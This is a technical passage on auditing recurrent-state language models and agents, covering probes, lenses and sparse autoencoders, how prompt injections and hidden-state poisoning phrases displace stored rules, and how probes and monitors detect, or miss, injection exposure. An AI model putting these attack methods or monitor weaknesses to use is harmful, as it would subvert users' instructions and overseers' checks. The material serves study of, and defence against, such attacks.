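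Effective rank is meant to measure how many directions a state uses, but researchers define it differently. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* counts the singular values (the strengths of a matrix's independent directions) that exceed one ten-thousandth of the largest. The median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a rank of about 1.2 by Nazari and Rusch's energy ratio. The count would give the same head a rank of 128 if its 127 weaker directions shared the rest of the energy equally.

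Under either definition, rank depends more on the head than on the text. In Qwen3-Next, the same heads were low-rank on prose, code and mathematics, and they stayed low-rank throughout generation. Only text that repeated in a loop clearly disturbed this pattern, lowering the rank and making it oscillate. A thirty-token rule can raise the rank by at most thirty, and once a head's rank has reached 128, gaining or losing a rule may not change it.

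High rank isn't a reliable sign that a head is important either. The low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning, while removing many high-rank heads had little effect on accuracy.

### Training a probe on the state

A probe can find content that these overall measures miss. Researchers train it on saved states labeled by a property such as whether the context opened with the email rule. Training finds a weight for each entry of the state so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. The probe then uses this sum to score new states. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

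Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, compared the recurrent state with the residual stream, the vector for the current token that the layers revise one after another. Qwen3.5-4B read programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, and a probe predicted whether the model's solution would be correct from either the state or the residual stream at the end of each problem. Young reduced both inputs to 64 numbers per example. At the best layer for each, the AUC was 0.93 from the state and 0.90 from the residual stream.

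This result is weak evidence that the state holds more. HumanEval has 164 problems, so if the model solves about half, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, which is nearly as large as the gap. Young calls the gap descriptive. The label also records whether the model succeeds, and a probe might predict that by recognising difficult problems, without finding anything like a stored instruction.

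Yarden and colleagues' profession classifiers came closer to what an audit needs, because their label was something the model had read earlier. They chose among 20 professions, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. A probe of this kind can only choose among labels it saw in training, so it could not write out an unknown rule.

A probe's high score also needs to be checked against simpler explanations. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tested whether a probe could tell from a model's residual stream which of an agent's tool calls depended on earlier ones. The probe reached an AUC of 0.869. A probe given only the positions of the calls reached 0.792, because the agent tended to make its calls in a standard order, and a probe on a network with random weights reached 0.755. Each baseline therefore achieved most of the improvement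 over guessing without using anything the model had learned.

For the email rule, an auditor would need both of these comparisons. A recurrent layer with random weights still stores its input, so a probe may be able to read the rule from its state too. In a third check, the auditor retrains the probe on shuffled labels, which should lower its AUC on new examples to 0.5.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much. If none of them contains a rule about outside email, the probe may learn to detect only the topic. Some should have a similarly worded rule with the opposite meaning, such as "email outside suppliers without asking". The test examples should use new wordings and new transcripts. All runs built on one transcript should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could recognise the transcript. Detecting that the context contains something unusual is an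 easier task. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.96 for probes that detect injected text from an agent's hidden vectors.

The state is also large enough for a probe to overfit. One head has 16,384 entries, and with fewer examples than that, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Young avoided this by keeping only the 64 directions along which the examples varied most. But this could discard the information about an old rule, because recent text causes most of the variation.

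An alternative is to give the probe only two vectors, u and q, and score each state by

uᵀSq

This probe has 256 weights per head and, like the head itself, reads the state with the query q and measures the result along u. The auditor can compare q with the queries the model produces during the purchase order. If q hardly overlaps with them, the rule is readable from the state, but with a query the model isn't using.

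A failed probe doesn't prove that the content is missing. Wagh and Singh trained one to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, and it accepted all 1,043 test sentences, including the 322 unacceptable ones. They attribute this to the states being nearly identical. But a probe on the same kind of input classified sentiment with 79% accuracy, so the states differed enough to be useful. The probe rescaled each example separately, which doesn't remove a component shared by all examples. Subtracting the average over the training examples and rescaling each entry might have helped. Averaging each state into a vector may also have discarded the relevant information.

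### Translating a state into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. For an open-ended search, an auditor would want a list of what the state contains. Koren and colleagues obtained such a list by projecting onto the vocabulary, but for tiny models trained only on recall. In a language model, many more layers transform each head's output before it affects the next word. The Jacobian lens estimates the combined effect of these layers.

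Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens for the residual stream, and Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended it to recurrent states. Its central quantity is a matrix of average derivatives for each layer:

J = average of ∂Z/∂s

Here s is the layer's state, flattened into one vector, and Z is the sum of the vectors that leave the model's last layer at the current and later positions. J estimates how much a small change in each entry of the state changes those final vectors. To read a state, the auditor computes Js and applies the model's final normalisation and output embedding, which give a score for every token in the vocabulary and so a ranked list of words. Fitting the lens needs no labels.

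Wang and Reid fitted J on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. The lens therefore averages over many contexts, although a stored item's effect depends on the gates and queries of the particular text. It also omits effects that appear more than 128 tokens later.

The test of the lens used prompts with a known intermediate concept. For the question "Which country borders the US state that contains the Space Needle?", the lens should find "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. Each concept's rank is its best rank in any layer. The score combines the shares of concepts that ranked in the top k, for k from 1 to 100, and equals 1 if every concept ranked first. It does not measure whether the model answers correctly.

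In Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the state lens did better than the residual lens on all six types of task, five of which appear in the table. The control combines the residual stream with a state whose entries Wang and Reid rearranged.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
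| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The large gaps for order of operations and typo correction are good evidence that the state holds intermediate results that the residual stream doesn't show as clearly. For poetry, the rearranged state did almost as well as the real one, so the improvement is weak evidence. The state's advantage was smaller in other models. It was ahead on five of six tasks in Mamba-1 and on four or five in two versions of Mamba-3.

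A concept can also remain visible in the state while it disappears from the residual stream. In the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" ranked first in one layer's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border". However, the lens can miss a concept that the model uses. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never reached the top 100 in the state, though the model correctly gave the month as 5.

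To measure persistence more systematically, Wang and Reid had the models read lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words ranked in the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for the hybrid Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. The averages for the residual streams of two transformers were 2.1 and 0.7. Mamba-2's average was only about a tenth of the number of words it had read by then.

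These counts depend heavily on the method and do not measure the state's capacity. Wang and Reid found 0.3 words instead of 7.5 when they examined only some of Mamba-1's layers. In Mamba-2, they found 18.6 words when they broke the lens output down into a sum of word directions instead of counting top-ranked words.

The lens is also poor evidence of what a text literally contained. It found "Seattle" because the model had inferred it, so "approval" might appear in the agent's state even if the system prompt had no rule about approval. Afendulev and colleagues' models wrongly recognised words related to a list they had read, which suggests the same risk. An auditor should therefore run the lens on contexts with similar subject matter but no rule.

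A list of words may not reveal an instruction even when it contains the right ones. "Email", "outside" and "ask" fit both a rule to ask first and a rule never to ask. Wang and Reid ran a related test, comparing prompts that told a model to focus on a concept, prompts that told it to suppress the concept, and a control. In Mamba-2's state, the concept reached the top five in 15% of cases with the focus prompts, 17% with the suppress prompts and 20% with the control, so the lens couldn't distinguish the instructions. This may be because Mamba-2 had no instruction tuning. In the residual stream of the transformer Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 38%, 7% and 7%.

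### Editing what the lens finds

If a decoded concept determines an answer, replacing the concept should change the answer. Wang and Reid tested this on 90 two-step questions by swapping the directions of two concepts in both the state and the residual stream. For example, if they replaced Einstein with Newton, the model should answer a question about the scientist's first name with "Isaac". Mamba-1 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 6 of 90 trials, Mamba-2 in 7, Mamba-3 in 6 and Nemotron in 15.

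The edits have a low success rate partly because these models struggle with the questions even without an edit. Unedited, Mamba-2 gave the correct original answer in only 25 of 90 trials. The edits' low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the decoded concept plays no role.

A stronger edit that always pushes towards the new concept made the model name that concept far more often. On a task that asked for an example of a category, such as a country, the new concept reached Mamba-2's top five in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for the exchange. But on the two-step questions, the models often answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". The edit had made a word more likely without making the model reason with it. Similarly, an agent edited this way might write the word "approval" but still act before receiving it.

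Reporting also varied widely between models. When Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the state and asked the model to name it, Nemotron put the right word first in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-2 did so in 4. They also supplied the beginning of an affirmative answer, so even Nemotron's result doesn't show that the model would notice such a change unprompted.

### Features shaped like single writes

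The lens starts from words, but a stored instruction may not correspond to any single word. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, without anyone specifying beforehand what they mean. It reconstructs each input as a sum of a few features. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is active.

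*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapts this method to recurrent states by restricting each feature to an outer product, vwᵀ, which is the form of a single write in Gated DeltaNet. For a 128 by 128 state, each feature then takes 256 numbers and can replace one of the model's own writes. An ordinary autoencoder would treat the same state as 16,384 separate numbers, and each feature could mix many writes.

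Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 features on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B as it processed 5,000 web texts. In the head he studied most closely, 316 features remained active on new text. Some responded to the punctuation after list numbers, and others to parts of a name that had just appeared or to continuations of factual statements. He reported no features for instructions or goals.

Young used the replacement test to check whether a feature can replace a real write. At a position where the feature was active, he removed the model's write, inserted the feature scaled by its activation, and let the model continue. He then measured how far the output probabilities moved from those of the unmodified model. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, they moved less than when he deleted the write without replacing it.

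This is a low standard, since a substitute can be better than deletion and still be poor. In layer 9, the median divergence from the original probabilities was 1.09 after deletion and 0.40 after replacement, so the feature avoided about 63% of the damage. In layers 1 and 17, it avoided less than 30%. A random feature did more damage than deletion in all three layers, so the direction of the learned features matters.

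Young also derived a formula for how a write changes the score of a possible next token:

change in score ≈ G(w·q)(v·u)

G is the product of the decay gates since the write, q is the current query, and u is the token's output embedding, mapped back to the head's value space. For a write of size one with G = 0.5, w·q = 0.4 and v·u = 2, the token's score rises by 0.4, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5. The product of G and w·q approximates the survival factor for the current query. It leaves out erasure, assuming that later keys hardly overlap with w.

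The formula fit the measured score changes with a median R² of 0.98 across eight features in one head. The main text describes this as a prediction with no fitted parameters, but the appendix shows that G was fitted to the measurements by least squares. The 0.98 is therefore stronger evidence for the form of the equation than for its ability to predict an effect from logged gates. When Young used the formula to choose new writes, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was 0.16.

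The method has not transferred well. On Mamba-2, replacement was better than deletion in 88.1% of positions, but the formula's R² was −0.07, so it predicted worse than a constant guess. On Qwen3.5-4B, R² was −0.05 and replacement was better than deletion in only 48% of positions, even though the dictionary for Qwen3.5-4B reconstructed its states with less error than the smaller model's dictionary. Young concludes that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that match the model's writes, and suggests training for that match directly.

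Editing features sometimes changes behaviour. In another layer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, strengthening features that were active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening a random feature did not reduce them. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words failed. Fewer than 1% of individual features match closely between training runs of Young's dictionary. An auditor who finds a feature for the email rule would need to keep that dictionary, because a newly trained one probably wouldn't contain the same feature.

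### From a readable rule to a rule in force

The table shows which of the three senses of "retained" each method could establish for a rule.

| Method | Readable | Retrievable | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, cosine or rank | No, though a difference between matched runs shows that the rule left some trace | No | No |
| Probe | Yes, for the property in its labels | No | Only with an edit that changes the action |
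| Jacobian lens | Yes, for concepts that fit in one token | Only with an edit that changes what the model reports | Only with an edit that changes the action |
| WriteSAE | Yes, if a feature reliably marks the rule | Only with an edit that changes what the model reports | Only with an edit that changes the action |

These entries describe what the methods could do, because none of the studies decoded an instruction or goal from a recurrent state. No published test of this kind seems to be available, though one may exist. The closest result may be in *State Soup* (2024). According to Young, Pióro and colleagues found that a Mamba model's states clustered by the task demonstrated in its examples. But states for translation and arithmetic would be much easier to tell apart than states for two versions of an email rule.

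Young's work on tuned states shows that a state can carry something that works like an instruction. He trained only the starting state of each recurrent layer in Qwen3.5-4B, which is normally zero, on about 48 correct programming solutions. With its weights unchanged, the model went from solving 48.8% of new problems to 72.2%. By the end of a prompt, the starting state's direct effect on the model's predictions had fallen to 0.03% by Young's measure. Yet in 23 of 27 newly solved problems, the model's answer differed from its original one at the first character. A faint trace can therefore change what a model does, presumably when two continuations are almost equally likely, so an auditor can't assume a rule has no effect just because its trace is small. A tuned state would also be a good test for reading methods, since its contents and its effect on behaviour are both known.

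To find out whether a readable rule is also in force, the auditor can remove what the probe reads and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. For the probe uᵀSq, with u and q of length one, the edit is

S ← S − (uᵀSq)uqᵀ

which makes the probe's score zero and leaves everything perpendicular to uqᵀ unchanged. The auditor makes this edit in the heads where the probe works, just before the purchase order, and in other runs removes equally large random components. If the agent asks before emailing in 90% of runs with the random edits and in 40% with the targeted one, the component that the probe reads was helping to keep the rule in force. If both figures are 90%, the agent may be relying on the attention cache, on other heads or on a copy of the rule that the probe doesn't detect.

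## Testing how injected text displaces or joins earlier instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. These attacks still work on current agents. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), injections in their original wording succeeded in at most 4% of tasks against each of seven agents. When attackers could revise the injections, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded in 31% to 95% of tasks.

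A recurrent layer processes injected text as a series of new writes to its state. If the email agent reads a planted instruction and then emails a supplier without asking, the new writes may have removed the old rule from the state, or they may have joined it and outweighed it. Which of these happens should depend on the layer's update rule.

### What each update rule predicts

*LinearKV* (2026), a paper on reusing saved states, puts Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet into one form. With the matrix oriented as in the earlier formulas, it is

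S ← ST + U

Injected text displaces an old instruction through T, which determines what happens to everything already in the state, and joins it through U, the new association.

Suppose a head stores the rule as a single association, with value v₁ at key k₁, and the injected text writes v₂ at key k₂. Both keys have length one, and their overlap is c = k₁·k₂. The table gives the readout at k₁ just after the injected write, where g is the product of all the decay gates since the rule was written and β is the write strength.

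| Update rule | Readout at the rule's key | What would confirm the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | v₁ + cv₂ | The rule's part keeps its full size, and more copies of the injection keep adding to v₂ |
| Pure decay | gv₁ + cv₂ | The rule's part shrinks exactly as the logged gates predict, whatever the injection is about |
| Delta rule | (1 − βc²)v₁ + βcv₂ | Injected text removes more of the rule when its keys overlap the rule's keys |
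| Gated delta rule | g(1 − βc²)v₁ + βcv₂ | Both of the last two effects appear |

In a plain sum, nothing removes the old rule, but it can still lose influence. With an overlap of 0.3, ten copies of the injection add 3v₂ to the readout. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and equally long, v₁ is then only 32% as long as the readout, so a layer that rescales its readout to a fixed length shrinks v₁'s contribution to 32% of that length.

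Under the delta rule, repeating an injection soon stops adding to its effect. As with the supplier emails built on one template, all the copies together can erase at most c² of the stored rule, and the injection's contribution to the readout never exceeds cv₂. The amount erased doesn't depend on v₂, so a neutral sentence that produces the same keys should erase as much as a hostile one. The neutral sentence is a useful control because it contains no instruction for the agent to obey.

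Decay weakens the earlier instruction more than the later one. With a constant gate of 0.999 and 2,000 tokens between the rule and the injection, the injected write is about 7.4 times as strong as the rule's, other things being equal. Later text shrinks both writes by the same factor, so in a head with pure decay, the ratio depends only on the distance between the two instructions. The injected tokens may also produce unusually low gates, which would erase much of the old content even if the passage didn't mention the rule.

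*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate gates for erasing and writing, so injected text could also clear the old rule without storing much in its place, or store a new instruction while leaving the old one intact.

### Four runs to tell the cases apart

An auditor can check these predictions with four contexts of equal length. Two begin with the rule and two with a neutral sentence. Later, one context of each kind contains the injection, and the other has neutral text in the same place. The auditor saves the state of each context right after that text. For the two contexts with the injection, the auditor subtracts the state without the rule from the state with it, then does the same for the two contexts without the injection. Each difference is what remains of the rule.

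If the two differences are equal, the injection only added to the state. If the difference with the injection is a smaller copy of the one with neutral text, lower gates have shrunk the rule. If its pattern has also changed, later keys have erased part of the rule. In Kimi Delta Attention, the separate gates for each dimension can also change the pattern, so the auditor has to check the logged gates. Like the earlier subtraction of states, this comparison is nearly exact only in a recurrent first layer.

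Behaviour alone can't confirm that decay is responsible. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in long papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads. Llama-3.1-8B followed them more often when they were in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front. We would expect this pattern from a model with decay gates, but Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer and has none.

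### Hidden-state poisoning

One detailed study, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), examines the low-gate case. It tests whether short phrases can make a model lose what it has just read, without giving it a new task. The model read the abstract of a research paper, then one of seven such phrases, then six unrelated abstracts, and then answered two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1.

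| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Range over the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | Recurrent | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | Recurrent | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | Hybrid | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion | Hybrid | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
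| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

Mamba lost 62% of its score on average, but its accuracy was low to begin with and fell only from about 62% to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Five of the seven phrases had a statistically significant effect. The loss doesn't seem to come from obeying a command to forget. In a larger set of phrases, one that told the model to forget lowered its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and a harmless phrase of the same form lowered it by 5.4.

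The seven phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2, sometimes raising its score. A targeted search then found that 37 of 95 phrases brought the score to zero. A score of zero is again only a modest drop in accuracy, because Mamba-2 initially answered only about 56% of the questions correctly. Mamba-2 has a single gate per head, so one low value clears the whole head, but a phrase has to lower the gates of many heads at once to do much damage.

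The comparison with transformers is only suggestive. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its score was already so low that it could hardly fall. SmolLM3's score could have fallen a lot and didn't, but SmolLM3 is instruction-tuned and far better at the task than Mamba. A fair test would need a recurrent model that does well on these questions without interference, and Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size.

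They also looked for signs of the attack inside Mamba. In blocks 28 to 37 of its 64, the output just after the phrase was larger with every phrase than with none. They report a correlation of −0.97 between the output size in block 29 and the retrieval score, and propose monitoring these blocks. However, the correlation rests on eight data points, and the scores and sizes printed in the paper give only −0.1 to −0.4, depending on which extra instructions the prompt contained. For one version of the prompt, the correlation returns to −0.97 if one phrase's retrieval score is set to zero. A parsing error that the paper describes and corrects would have produced that zero, so the published correlation was probably calculated before the correction.

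A detector built on the same idea has better support. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) trained a classifier on Mamba's block outputs to flag malicious tokens in 2,483 résumés. Each résumé also appeared in a clean copy and in a copy with harmless phrases at the same positions, so the classifier couldn't rely on position. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99.3% for whole documents. It was 91.6% for phrases structurally unlike those in training.

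The classifier uses individual dimensions as well as overall sizes, so it doesn't depend on the doubtful correlation. At about 1,000 tokens per second, it would take a little over three minutes to process the email agent's 200,000 tokens. But it uses a separate copy of Mamba to recognise a type of text, so it can't show whether the agent's own model has lost a rule.

### How far attention protects a hybrid

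Jamba's near-perfect scores suggest that attention can make up for a damaged state, at least on lookup tasks. Seven of every eight Jamba layers are Mamba layers, yet none of the seven phrases lowered its score. Nemotron-3-Nano has proportionally more attention, and only one phrase lowered its score, from about 95% correct to 84%.

Jamba's score fell to zero on one optimised input containing a special control token. This is weak evidence of a fault in its recurrent layers, because Pythia, a pure transformer, also scored zero on that input. The scoring is also in doubt, because the appendix marks Mamba's zero on the control token alone as a parsing error. The instruction-tuned transformers were unaffected.

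Le Mercier and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that Jamba is vulnerable. On a standard injection benchmark, planted instructions succeeded against Jamba at a rate of 0.49 alone and 0.74 with a disruptive prefix. The same prefix raised the rate from 0.40 to 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But another prefix raised the larger Llama's rate to 0.40, nearly the same proportional increase as Jamba's. A prefix can also make an injection more persuasive without erasing anything from the state, so higher attack success doesn't show that the state lost the original task.

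The retrieval test also favours hybrids, because attention is good at tasks like answering true-or-false questions about an abstract. Afendulev and colleagues found that two hybrids with only the KV cache could often look up facts but stopped following a language instruction. A poisoned hybrid might therefore answer every question about its system prompt and still stop obeying it. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

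Even lookup can depend on the recurrent layers, because they help build the query. When Zeng and colleagues removed the output of the layers that do this, Qwen3.5-27B still answered every dictionary question correctly, but accuracy fell to 34% in a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the same family. It fell to zero in the 1-billion-parameter Granite-4.0-H, which has only four attention layers out of 40. Removing a layer's output is harsher than corrupting its state, but the results vary so much that one hybrid's resilience is a poor guide to another's.

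### Probes that detect exposure to an injection

If injected text leaves a trace in a model's internal vectors, a probe could detect it before the agent acts. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* trained such probes on eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi K3. The probes had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98 on combinations of tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from their training data.

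The agents often obeyed the injections anyway. But the probe's signal is useful, even if it's unclear exactly what it represents. When the researchers used it to insert a short warning into the model's reasoning, attack success on difficult tasks fell from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B.

High AUCs can also come from shortcuts. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the last tool output. The classifier had no access to the model, but it reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test because injections in the benchmark arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer. Testing on new data doesn't expose this shortcut, because the new data share the pattern.

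Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. Adding such cases to the training data cut these false alarms to 17% and 11%. At a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still detected 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the retrained probes flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

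The labels in both studies also pose a problem for a memory audit, because they mark a moment as positive only if the *latest* tool result contains an injection. Ten steps later, the injected instruction may still be in memory, but the label is negative. The probes therefore learn to detect the arrival of an injection, and an auditor who wants to know whether the instruction is still stored would have to relabel the data.

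### Predicting whether the agent will obey

An agent can read an injection and ignore it, so detecting exposure doesn't predict harm. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tested this difference on 240 attacked runs of Qwen2.5-7B, 141 of which led to an unsafe tool call. A probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others, including clean ones, detected exposure with an AUC of 1.000. Its AUC for predicting, before the action, which attacked runs would become unsafe was only 0.67.

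Retraining the same type of probe on attacked runs alone raised this to 0.76, and a better classifier reached 0.85. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the context reached 0.855. The internal vectors contain information about the coming decision, but apparently no more than the visible text does.

There may also be no decision to detect when the agent first reads the injection. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents up to that moment and then let them continue several times. For Qwen3-8B, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes without reasoning and 62% with it. The rest depended on what the model happened to generate afterwards, which no probe can read in advance. Later in the reasoning, probes on the model's hidden states didn't detect the decision any earlier than classifiers that read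 the text.

None of these probes read a recurrent state. Sinha's three models are transformers, and so are the Qwen3 models that Jia and colleagues studied most closely. The other two studies include hybrids, among them Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 in one and Nemotron-3-Nano in the other, but their probes read the current token's vector. No one has tested whether a probe of the recurrent state matrix could detect an old injection or predict that the model will obey it.

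### A test with harmless instructions

An auditor can use harmless requests instead of real attacks to test how injected text affects an earlier rule. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes the SEP dataset, which has 9,160 such requests, each asking the model to include a particular word in its answer. Each request appears once among the instructions, where the model should obey it, and once in the data, where it shouldn't. The separation score is the share of requests obeyed in the instructions that the model doesn't obey in the data.

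When a requested word is missing from the output, we can't tell whether the model processed the request and declined it or never processed it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) avoids this problem by designing each test so that each possibility gives a different output. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a text, and the planted question is which state Stanford University is in. A model answers "California" if it obeys the question, adds Stanford to the list if it treats the question as ordinary data, and leaves Stanford out if it overlooks the question.

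To test displacement, the auditor also has to score whether the agent still follows the original rule. For the email agent, a document in a sandbox could contain a request to put the word "heron" in every subject line. This request doesn't conflict with the rule to ask before emailing outsiders, so the agent can follow both, either one alone, or neither.

| Asks before sending | Writes "heron" | Likely explanation |
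|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The injection had little effect |
| Yes | Yes | The injected instruction joined the rule |
| No | Yes | The injected instruction displaced or outweighed the rule |
| No | No | The text disrupted the rule without taking its place, or the rule had already failed |

A second version should conflict with the rule, for example by saying that emails to a fictional test supplier need no approval. The auditor can run both versions in the four contexts described above, because an injection can change behaviour even when there is no rule to displace. Suppose that with neutral text the agent asks first in 90% of runs with the rule and 20% without it. With the conflicting injection, the figures are 55% and 5%, so the rule's effect falls from 70 percentage points to 50. The injection lowers the rate by 35 points in runs with the rule, but it also lowers it by 15 points in runs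 without the rule, so only the other 20 points are evidence that it weakened the rule.

The distance from the rule to the injection and the distance from the injection to the decision both matter. Setting each to 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens gives nine combinations. If decay alone determines the outcome, lengthening the first distance should favour the injected instruction, while lengthening the second should weaken both the rule and the injected instruction. Repeating the injection ten times in some runs, and replacing it with neutral text on the same subject in others, would test the predictions for the plain sum and the delta rule.

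The same calculation as for other behavioural tests gives the number of different transcripts, but each transcript also needs repeated runs. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same task by a reasoning agent disagreed up to 35% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, identifying the usual outcome with 90% confidence took 3 to 11 runs per task in three of the four task sets.

In a hybrid model, the auditor should finish by swapping states between the injected context and its neutral counterpart, both of which contain the rule. If the agent stops asking when only the recurrent state comes from the injected context, the injection acted through that state. If it stops asking only when the KV cache comes from the injected context, the model is reading the planted text directly through attention, and even a perfectly preserved recurrent state would not have prevented the failure.

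## Monitoring a running agent and restoring lost instructions

Tests before deployment give an average over many transcripts, but a particular session may contain a planted instruction or a long stretch of text that erases the rule from memory. An overseer can watch for this while the agent runs. The signals that take the least compute show only that the rule may be gone, and the most informative one requires extra runs of the model.

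### What to log during a run

The gate share of the rule in each head is the product of all decay gates since the model read the rule. It takes almost no space to log, at one number per head, or 1,728 numbers for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The logging program adds up the logarithms of the gates, because the product soon becomes too small to store accurately. The gate share normally falls gradually. A sudden drop in many slow heads means that some passage has cleared them, as hidden-state poisoning might. But the gate share doesn't show erasure by the delta rule or growing crosstalk, and it doesn't count copies of the rule that the model wrote later.

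Readouts at the rule's own keys also pick up erasure and crosstalk. The overseer saves the keys and values of the rule's tokens when the model first reads them. To check the rule later, it multiplies the current state by each key and compares the result with the saved value. For a thirty-token rule, the keys and values take 53 MB at four bytes per number, about half as much as the state itself. A check takes about 1.7 billion arithmetic operations. Ma and colleagues count 12.1 billion for a single prompt token in the same model, so a check every 1,000 tokens adds almost nothing to the total computation.

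Each snapshot of the state always takes 113.2 MB, so saving one every 10,000 tokens uses 1.1 GB over a 100,000-token session. The overseer mainly uses these snapshots to test a copy of the agent. The overseer gives the copy a dummy email tool and a request that calls for an outside email, then checks whether it asks before sending. The real agent never reads the request, so the test doesn't refresh the rule in its memory. If the agent would break the rule in 38% of cases, one test catches the problem only 38% of the time, but five independent tests catch it 91% of the time. Five tests from one snapshot share a context, so they will probably catch it somewhat less often.

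A snapshot is useful only with the attention cache and the short convolution's inputs from the same point. *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (2026) notes that a server reusing a saved prefix can find the attention entries without recovering the whole memory.

### Self-recall error

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2025), in *LoLA*, propose a measure that suits these readouts. The self-recall error is the distance between a stored value and what the state now returns for its key:

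SRE(k, v) = ‖Hᵀφ(k) / (s·φ(k)) − v‖

H is the recurrent state, φ is a learned function that the layer applies to keys and queries, and s is the sum of φ(k) over all stored keys. The division turns the readout into a weighted average of the stored values. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention don't divide, so their error is ‖Sk − v‖.

McDermott and colleagues plotted this error for a plain linear-attention layer and found that it started small for the first few pairs but soon grew as the model read more text. A check just after the system prompt would therefore miss most of the damage.

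In a layer with decay, the raw error can also be misleading. Suppose one readout contains 10% of the stored value plus crosstalk with 5% of the value's length, and another contains 90% of the value plus crosstalk with 90% of the value's length. The relative error is about 0.90 in both cases, but the first readout is much closer in direction to the stored value, with a cosine of 0.89 compared with 0.71 for the second. Since current layers rescale their readouts, the cosine is the better alarm signal, and the readout's length helps show how much influence it has.

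Before interpreting the numbers, the overseer should remove the component along the head's average value, because the state sink would otherwise make almost any value look partly recalled. The overseer should also run the same check with keys and values from a rule the agent has never read, to get a baseline for accidental agreement.

Even a perfect readout shows only that the rule can be read with its original keys, so the test on a copy of the agent is still necessary.

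### False alarms

Suppose a detector wrongly reports a loss in 1% of checks, and the overseer checks every 1,000 tokens in a 100,000-token run. If the errors are independent, 63% of runs that lose no instructions will still have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

If the rule is lost in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the detector catches 18 of those losses but raises false alarms in about 621 of the 980 clean runs, only about 3% of the runs with an alarm have a real problem. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean runs, the detector can raise a false alarm in only about one check in 10,000. If it still catches the same 18 losses, about 64% of the runs with an alarm then have a real problem.

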